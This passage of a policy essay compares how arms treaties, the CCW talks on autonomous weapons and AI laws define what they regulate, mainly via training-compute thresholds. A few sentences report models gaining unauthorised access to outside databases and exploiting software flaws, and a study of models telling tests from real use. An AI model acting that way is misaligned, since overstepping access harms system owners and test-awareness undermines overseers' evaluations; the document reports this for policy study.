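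Reagan never used the broad reading. In October 1985 he decided, in *NSDD 192*, that it was "fully justified" but "moot", because SDI would keep to its existing plan. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complained to colleagues that one space test, Delta 181, had been "redesigned to miss", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Late in 1987 Congress refused money for tests outside the narrow reading, and it renewed the restriction every year. In 1988 the Senate approved the next arms treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, on the condition that the President interpret a treaty as he and the Senate understood it when the Senate approved it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

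The reinterpretation also weakened the American complaint that the Soviet Union was building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty's documents allowed large radars for tracking objects in space, and Moscow said this was one of them, so the charge depended on reading that exception in light of the whole treaty. The day after McFarlane's broadcast, Nitze warned him in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* that isolating individual sentences might not help the United States. Four years later Moscow admitted that the radar was a violation.

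Officials could recognise an interceptor, but even the narrow reading did not settle what counted as a component of a laser system. A mirror in orbit that redirects a beam from the ground might be a component, or it might only help the system work. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested to Nitze that the governments list the new technologies and set a numerical limit for each major part. The treaty would apply only to tests above the limit. The proposal would have replaced a general phrase with a control list and thresholds, once engineers knew enough to write them. The governments never agreed on such a list.

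The phrase "other physical principles" also had doubtful cases. An official memorandum attached to Sofaer (1988), *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State*, discusses whether it covered space-based weapons that destroy a warhead by colliding with it. These weapons were rockets, like the interceptors of 1972, but they used new sensors to find their targets. On the broad reading, the United States could test them in space only if the phrase covered them.

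The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001 and left the treaty six months later (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). It wanted to build a nationwide defence, and the one it built relied on radar-guided interceptor rockets, the technology the drafters had listed by name.

### New START and the "new kinds" clause

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a weaker clause. A party that believed "a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" could raise the question in a joint commission. The treaty did not prohibit the other party from deploying the weapon while the commission discussed it.

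In 2010 the United States expected to be the side inventing new weapons. It was developing non-nuclear gliders that could fly between continents, and said it would not treat them as a new kind of strategic offensive arm. Russia's parliament wanted the two countries to settle such questions before either side deployed such weapons. The positions reversed after President Putin announced several new weapons in March 2018, including Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo; and Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft. The United States argued that these were new kinds and wanted to discuss them. Russia replied that the treaty covered only land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, and that adding anything else would take an amendment.

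Russia treated Avangard, a nuclear-armed glider it announced at the same time, differently. Avangard rides on an intercontinental ballistic missile, which the treaty already counted, so the ordinary definition covered it without the clause on new kinds. Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019. For the other three weapons, the United States had only a right to raise the subject. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with the dispute unresolved.

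### Changing the rules by vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by limiting the chemicals listed in its annexes. Its parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by an "adjustment". They try for consensus first, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. In 2007 the parties used this power to bring forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, and no parliament had to ratify the change.

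Adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol's list takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. This is much slower than tightening limits on a chemical already listed, which the parties can do by vote. Manufacturers adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as substitutes for chemicals that damage ozone, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. From 2009 some governments proposed adding them to the list, while India and others objected that an ozone treaty was the wrong place to deal with warming. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, it took effect in 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022. The parties can now speed up the reduction of HFCs by vote.

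The voting power therefore covers numbers and timetables for things the parties have already agreed to control. A new invention still has to go through the slow procedure, unless it is a form of something on the list.

Arms control treaties rarely go even this far, mainly because an outvoted state has more to lose. It might have to give up a weapon that it thinks keeps it safe, and it would probably leave the treaty instead, as most arms treaties allow. Losing a vote on refrigerants means having to replace them sooner, and the protocol has a fund that helps poorer countries pay. In a treaty between two superpowers, neither can outvote the other. The easier procedures in arms control, such as the one for changing the chemical schedules, mostly don't change the basic prohibition.

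Legislatures can also block a change to a definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the ABM Treaty had no precise line between the defences it limited and those against shorter-range missiles. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed on one, based partly on the speeds of the interceptor and the target. Republican senators treated this as a change to the treaty that needed a two-thirds vote, and the agreements never took effect. Courts can object too, as a US federal appeals court did in 2006 when it held that an ordinary decision of the Montreal Protocol's parties, as opposed to an adjustment, was not binding American law. The court ruled this way partly because it doubted that Congress could delegate lawmaking to an international body.

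In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when the parties to a treaty capping the computing power used to train an AI model should raise the cap. None of the arms and environmental treaties in the survey sets conditions for its own end. Finke recommends that the parties set up an organisation at the start and let it specify, after a fixed period, the conditions for developing AI safely. A state could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre.

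A cap on computing power is a number, so it is better suited to a vote than a definition of dangerous AI. But choosing the conditions for safe development means deciding what the treaty is meant to prevent, a decision governments have usually reserved for themselves. Finke ranks accurate conditions above national sovereignty, assuming that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. But the negotiators of 1972, who had lived through that decade, still left every decision about future missile defences to the two governments.

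## Autonomous weapons: a definition still being negotiated

The American and Soviet negotiators of 1972 postponed their rules on future missile defences. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the blinding laser protocol, have instead spent more than a decade trying to define autonomous weapons in advance, and armies have begun using early versions while the negotiations continue.

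In November 2013 the parties agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, roughly those that find and attack targets on their own. After three years of informal meetings they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus and first met in 2017. In 2023 they asked the group to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The mandate was for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put his proposals into a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions.

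### Paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the group's final report, dated 4 September 2026, contains what the chair called a "working characterization", a softer term than "definition". Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, examines it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (*EJIL: Talk!*, 2026). Under this characterization, a lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

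Earlier wordings appear in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British campaign group Article 36, and in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

| Date | Wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | "after activation, can select and engage a target" | Starting point |
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" that can "identify, select, and engage" | Adds identification and a link between the parts |
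| September 2026 | "operating together" and "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" | Loosens the link and adds loss of life |

On an ordinary reading, a drone hunting for tanks identifies a target when its software matches a shape in the camera image to a tank, selects the target when it chooses that tank to attack, and engages when it dives. An operator who told the drone beforehand to look for tanks has not intervened, because under a subparagraph, setting the parameters of a target does not take a system out of the description.

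That subparagraph included the word "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says some delegations feared that the extra verb would narrow the scope. The worry makes sense because "and" joins the three verbs, so a government could argue that a weapon reacting to a simple signal selects and fires but never identifies anything. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, France had warned in September 2025 that trying to define "identify" would fail, as the attempt to define "lethality" had.

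The dispute over lethality had lasted a decade. Panama objected that lethality is not a category in the law of war, which protects people from injury as well as death. South Korea wanted the plain meaning of "lethal" in the main sentence, because the word is in the group's mandate. The compromise put "loss of life" in the main sentence but kept a subparagraph that covers a weapon able to kill even when its users only injure people or destroy objects.

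### Capability instead of design

Protocol IV covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and some delegations wanted a similar design test for autonomous weapons. Ireland called that another loophole, according to the 31 August transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Before the report was adopted, In den Bosch said in a United Nations transcript that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for or its primary function. He added that the group had considered proposals of that kind and had not adopted them.

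A definition based on what a system can do suits software. An engineer can measure a laser's output, but one software update can remove a drone's need for human permission to fire. Under a design test, the owner could have argued that the drone was built to require permission. But the definition is broad. Sari observes that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the device that spots a target and the one that fires may change from one attack to the next. A component might then count as part of a weapon merely because it could feed into an attack, and a state might have to give it the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. In den Bosch told delegates that "operating together" meant the same as "functionally integrated". Sari reasonably doubts this, since integrated parts are normally built for each other and parts that operate together need not be.

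An exclusion in paragraph 25 does the most to narrow the definition. It leaves out any system whose users have themselves chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. The exclusion was meant to keep out fire-and-forget missiles, which home in on a target by themselves after launch. A category such as "enemy tanks" does not count as a specific group, because the weapon would still choose which tanks to attack.

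Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland thought the exclusion too generous because circumstances can change after a person chooses a target. A missile that flies for two minutes towards a column its crew has just seen is carrying out their decision, but a drone that circles for six hours waiting for the column to reappear may encounter a convoy of refugees on the same road instead. Brazil proposed adding a reference to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would require a person to have picked each one. The chair's phrase remained, so whether the exclusion covers a weapon still depends on how long after a person's choice an attack can be said to carry it out.

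### Three weapons, four definitions

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons dates from 2012 and was revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A weapon that attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has chosen counts as semi-autonomous, and the idea of a chosen group is very close to the exclusion in paragraph 25.

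The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Someone switches the weapon on, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a stored "target profile". The user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC accepts that landmines also fit this description.

China's 2018 working paper listed five features of an autonomous weapon. It must carry a lethal payload, act without human control throughout its task, and be impossible to stop once it has started. It must also kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

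| Weapon | Paragraph 25 | US directive | ICRC | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile battery in automatic mode | Covered | Covered, but exempt from special review when defending a manned base | Covered | Not covered, since the crew can shut it down |
| Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles until it detects a radar | Covered, since its users choose a class of target | Covered | Covered | Not covered, since it attacks only radars and does not learn |
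| Drone that searches an area and picks its own targets | Covered | Covered, with review by senior officials | Covered | Covered only if it also has all the other features |

The Patriot is capable of engaging a target with loss of life, since American batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003 and killed their crews. It is the least obvious entry because people think of it as a defense against missiles. A loitering munition that an operator steers onto a chosen vehicle falls outside all four definitions.

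China's definition covers almost no weapons, because a weapon must meet all of its conditions at once. A weapon that its owner could not stop and that killed regardless of target would endanger the owner's troops and break the law of war, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so no commander would order one. China could therefore support a ban on using such weapons, as it did in April 2018, without giving up any project. In 2022 it used the same features to define "unacceptable" systems and proposed lighter rules for others. That approach is more defensible, but the ban would still cover almost nothing. Britain had a similar definition. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent", and the government said it had no intention of building such weapons. A House of Lords committee complained the next year that this definition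 was out of step with those of other governments.

The wider definitions are easier to accept because they forbid less. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that meets the definition goes to a review. Paragraph 25 defines which weapons the report's other paragraphs regulate, and several delegations stressed that meeting this definition does not make a weapon unlawful. The report's prohibitions mostly restate the existing law of war. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban that went further, on systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that comes almost directly from the landmine treaties. The ban would have prohibited using the drone in the table to hunt soldiers but would not have affected the Patriot or the Harpy. The group did not adopt it.

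### The weapons arrive

In 2021 United Nations investigators reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that its operators could program to attack without a data link. It remains disputed whether any of the munitions attacked that way. In Ukraine, jamming gave both armies a practical reason for autonomy, since a drone that loses its radio link is useless unless it can finish the attack alone. Commonly, the pilot locks onto a vehicle and software flies the drone the rest of the way. Paragraph 25 does not cover that drone, because a person chose the target, but it does cover a version that finds its own.

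In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. A year later the number was 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Bangladesh warned that waiting would let technology overtake what the group had agreed. In August the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president said that "the risks have intensified", but their appeal stopped short of calling for a blanket ban, according to Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

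Governments with such weapons in production or service became more careful about the wording. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, stated for the record that paragraph 25 was only descriptive and that human control need not be constant. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. India asked that rules not stigmatise the technology. Governments were also cautious outside Geneva. More than 60 countries endorsed a 2024 blueprint for responsible military AI, but only 35 of the 85 at the following summit signed its successor, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

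Much was cut from the September report in its last week. In den Bosch deleted a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully, because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Human Rights Watch attributes other cuts, including the removal of references to design and development, ethics, and predictability, to Russia, the United States and a few other states.

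### "Elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, considered a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority backed. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, as Løvold recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text on screen still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

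On 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft it, and the parties will then decide whether the instrument will be binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty, arguing that the law of war was not written for machines that make targeting decisions. Austria had said in September that without common rules each government would interpret the law its own way. By the middle of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the figure as including states that were only open to negotiating.

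Russia had presented its objections to the preparatory committee, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. It held that existing law fully applies, saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. It also said each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and in September it had asked for more years of technical work on how existing rules apply.

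The November deadlock was about whether to have new rules at all, and the long argument over the definition was mostly a result of that disagreement. Russia and the United States had both accepted the definition in paragraph 25 eleven weeks earlier. The American delegate praised it as flexible and clear, and said that a description had "long eluded us" partly because the group had to avoid making it too broad or too narrow. But Russia would not accept a commitment to negotiate.

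The lack of an agreed description also gave governments that disliked the idea of a treaty an excuse, because they could say that nobody yet knew what it would cover. That excuse has now gone. But agreement came easily in September partly because no prohibition depended on the description, and the paragraph allows for later changes. If the experts attach a prohibition to the description, the arguments over "capable", "loss of life" and "specific group of targets" will return, and they will then matter to people who build weapons.

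### Is the laser ban a precedent?

Campaigners have cited the blinding laser protocol since the talks began, because states adopted it under the same convention before armies had fielded the weapon. Human Rights Watch argued at length in 2015 that autonomous weapons and blinding lasers both offend the public conscience and would spread quickly once somebody built them. Opponents of the laser ban in the 1990s had also said that existing law was enough and that a ban would hamper useful technology. States banned blinding lasers anyway, and went on using rangefinders and dazzlers.

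The law professor Rebecca Crootof called the protocol a poor precedent the same year. She pointed out that autonomous weapons were already in service, especially in missile defences. They offered speed and could work without a radio link, whereas armies could do without blinding lasers. The laser ban also applied to one narrow effect, while autonomy can be added to almost any weapon. Sean Watts, another law professor, similarly argued that states tend to regulate weapons they have little use for and resist rules on effective ones.

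The history of the laser talks mostly supports Crootof's argument. The United States gave up only a rifle attachment of modest value, and armies whose drones face jamming every day are not offering a comparable sacrifice. Her argument is weaker against a narrow rule such as the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which, like the laser protocol, would leave most of the technology unrestricted. But that rule would be harder to verify than the laser protocol. Inspectors could tell a blinding laser from a rangefinder by its power, but a drone that looks for tanks and one that looks for soldiers may differ only in a software file.

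## How existing AI laws define the most capable models

Delegates in Geneva could agree on a description of autonomous weapons partly because no duty depended on it. Lawmakers who regulate frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, needed a definition that companies could apply at once. Nearly all chose a threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which would take 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about four months at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

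### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". It defined the term twice, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, quotes both versions. The main definition was based on capability. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performed well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", or could easily be modified to do so. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model with the underlying ability counted even if its safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

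A company could not be sure whether its model met that description, so the order also set a temporary test to apply until the Commerce Department wrote technical criteria. The test covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For general-purpose models, training compute alone determined coverage. The Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10²⁶ threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the rule was final.

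No company released a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations while the order was in force. The first was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The order's lower threshold for biological data, however, covered at least one model, ESM3, which designs proteins and took about 10²⁴ operations to train.

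### Two versions of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of "covered models" to guard against catastrophic harm. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model of 2024 on commonly used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The definition would therefore have reached models trained with less compute as training methods improved. Its weakness was that there was no 10²⁶ model to compare against, since the Institute's paper puts the most capable models of the time at 5 × 10²⁵ operations or fewer.

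After companies complained that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the capability clause with a cost floor. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could reset the compute figures, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts.

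The cost floor excluded nothing in 2024, because a training run of that size cost more than $100 million. The four-month run described above uses about 70 million chip-hours, so the floor would have exempted it once the price of an hour on an H100 fell below about $1.40. The final version was meant to exclude capable models that were cheap to train, which the May version was meant to cover. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

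### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Another article defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

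Exceeding the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that a model belongs in the class. The provider can argue otherwise, but it carries the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, considering criteria such as the size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. For models that run AI agents, the Commission has said that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive.

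The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. An internal Commission note made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months but had not committed to changing it. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August with the figure unchanged, and sent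 providers its first requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The research group Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. Since the definition moves with the best models while the presumption stays at 10²⁵, the companies most likely to want a rebuttal are those that have fallen behind. They have to notify the Commission and then prove that their product is worse than a rival's, which few companies will want to put in writing. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects more broadly to the compute thresholds. The Act began with a technologically neutral definition of AI systems, and lawmakers added the thresholds after ChatGPT appeared, which CERRE regards as a significant departure.

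### SB 53, the RAISE Act and their copies

California tried again with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. The number of operations alone determines which foundation models are frontier models. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it "intends to use" that much computing power, so the law combines a numerical threshold with tests of design and intention.

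Only a "large" developer, one whose group had annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Revenue is another proxy, and a laboratory with billions in investment but no sales would be exempt from this requirement, though it would still have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Under the Act, it should favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets those tests better than any measure of capability, so the review is more likely to change the compute threshold than to replace it. The definition is also supposed to apply to models "at the frontier", but a fixed threshold will identify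 those models less well each year.

New York's RAISE Act now uses California's language. The first version had a cost floor of $100 million and covered distilled models, which developers train on the answers of a larger model, but Maldonado notes that an amendment in March 2026 removed both. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a new office in the financial regulator can recommend updates from 2028. It can also make rules to implement the Act, but nothing expressly allows it to change the threshold. Illinois adopted the same definitions in July 2026 and added a mandatory outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would put the same threshold into federal law.

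| Definition | Compute figure | Role of the figure | Who may change it | General-purpose models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, placeholder | 10²⁶ | Necessary and sufficient | Commerce Department | None released while it was in force |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | 10²⁶ | Sufficient, not necessary | Partly adjusted itself, through the capability clause | Never became law |
| SB 1047, final | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Necessary, not sufficient | State agency from 2027, for compute only | Never became law |
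| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Rebuttable presumption | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | More than 30 by mid-2025 |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Necessary and sufficient | Legislature | Roughly 10 to 30 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Necessary and sufficient | Legislature | The same group, from January 2027 |

The range for SB 53 comes from Epoch AI, which projected about ten models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026, thirty by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so any count relies on estimates.

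Maldonado calls the burden on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk a "compliance tax". She is right that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover hundreds, but how much that matters depends on what the law requires. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 mainly aims to produce evidence for later policy, and a disclosure law can cover a few dozen extra models without much harm. Illinois's audits cost more than disclosure, and a ban that covered the wrong models would do far more harm than either.

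### A proxy for a proxy

The Institute's paper points out that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A definition that relies on two proxies can easily stop serving its purpose, because either one can fail on its own.

Capability is an uncertain guide to risk. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, differed in their safeguards and in who could use them, and a compute figure reflects neither difference. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre have therefore proposed measuring a model's "reach", or how many people use it, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Reach suits harms that grow with use, such as manipulation, but is of little use for assessing the risk of a biological attack, for which one user is enough.

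The link between compute and capability is weakening, partly because developers can derive smaller models from strong ones. Maldonado lists four ways to do this: distillation, quantization (rounding the weights to shorter numbers), pruning and sparse upcycling. California's SB 53 handles pruning and quantization better than her argument suggests, because both modify an existing model and the law still counts the original training run. The main gap is distillation. A developer could collect answers to millions of questions from a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, then train a new model on them with 10²⁴. The new model is not a modification of the old one, so it would probably fall outside SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models only if their computing cost exceeded $5 million, and a run of 10²⁴ operations would probably cost less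 than that.

A developer can also stay under the threshold by training efficiently. By outside estimates, DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its competitive V3 model, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

### How fast 10²⁶ goes out of date

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. After three years, a developer would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations (10²⁶ ÷ 3³) to match what 10²⁶ could do at the start. The executive order's figure of 10²⁶ was three years old in October 2026.

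The best public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months, or fallen close to threefold a year. The likely range for the halving time was five to fourteen months.

| Halving time | Improvement per year | Operations needed after three years to match 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
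| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²³ |

At the central rate, such a model now falls below both the American threshold of 10²⁶ and the European threshold of 10²⁵. At the slowest rate, it would still be above the European one. The data end in 2023, so they cannot show whether progress has sped up since. Developers' spending on the largest training runs has grown quickly, so more models cross 10²⁶ every year. The American threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models while covering a growing number of ordinary ones.

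Work after the main training run lowers the figure again. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the enhancements they surveyed, such as access to tools and better prompting, improved results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the computation in the original run. A fivefold gain would reduce 4.4 × 10²⁴ to about 9 × 10²³. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, but an extra 1 per cent hardly changes the total. Counting it matters more for reinforcement learning, since by mid-2025 xAI was using about as much computation on it for Grok 4 as on the model's initial training. The calculation assumes that nobody improves the 10²⁶ model in the same way. If its developer does, the gap between the two models stays the same.

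A model can also use more computation on each answer by reasoning for longer or trying several solutions. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that developers could often cut training computation about tenfold by using ten or more times as much at run time. That would bring 4.4 × 10²⁴ down to about 4 × 10²³. These gains overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the decay.

None of the thresholds in these laws counts run-time computation. A legislature would find it hard to include it in a threshold, because nobody knows during training how much of it a future user will use. The same model might be harmless when a student asks it for a quick answer and dangerous when a government runs it on one problem for a week.

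### Compute thresholds or capability tests

Training compute still has practical advantages. A developer reserves its chips months ahead, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. The EU can therefore require providers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold (recital 112, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman). According to Orrick, this may be before training ends. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide, and an auditor can check the total from usage records without examining the model. In April 2025 comments on California's draft policy report, the Institute for Law and AI argued that a compute threshold, though imperfect, was the best available "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar".

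Checking whether a model crosses a compute threshold is easy only if everyone agrees on what to count. A developer might use 7 × 10²⁵ operations on initial training, 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and another 2 × 10²⁵ having an older model write training data. The EU's recitals include synthetic data generation, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's text does not mention it, so a lawyer could argue for 9 × 10²⁵, just under the state's threshold of 10²⁶. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project uses, which would close this gap.

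Capability tests measure something closer to the harm, such as whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen, and a cheaper training method does not make their results obsolete. Events in 2026 strengthened the case for them. *Trust but Verify* notes that models have now found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic that June concerned what two models could do, regardless of their training compute.

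The main objection, as the Institute's paper explains, is that testers can usually measure a capability only after training, so a law based on it can govern a model's release but not its development. A result also depends on how hard the testers try and on whether the model recognises the test. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could often tell test conversations from real ones. It scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for people. Tests may also be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's own danger threshold, though it had not established that it had.

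Compute thresholds and capability evaluations work better together. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute first, to identify models that need a closer look, and then evaluations, to decide what their developers should do about them. The EU Act comes closest to this, because it presumes that a model above its compute threshold is highly capable but lets the developer contest that, and the Commission can accept or reject the developer's case. In California, the compute threshold determines which models the law covers, and large developers then write their own capability thresholds.

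A filter based on training compute still needs updating, because a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. A threshold that covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would take in a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, and it would rise with the largest run without any vote. But regulators would have to know the size of that run, which companies often keep secret, and a dangerous model would fall outside the law merely because someone had trained a much larger one.

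The Institute's paper offers a different way to release models from regulation, based on American chemicals law. Manufacturers need permission to make a "new" substance, meaning one missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory. A similar rule for AI would cover a model until regulators understood its capabilities and risks, which fits the word "frontier" well. It would also require an agency with the staff and access to study each model.

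In the United States, an agency also needs the legal power to change a definition. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Institute's paper therefore advises Congress to authorise updates explicitly, but not too narrowly. An agency that could only raise or lower a compute figure might be unable to switch to another measure if training compute stopped tracking capability. American officials had to change measures in 2006, when they replaced MTOPS.

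## Proposed bans on superintelligence and what their definitions cover

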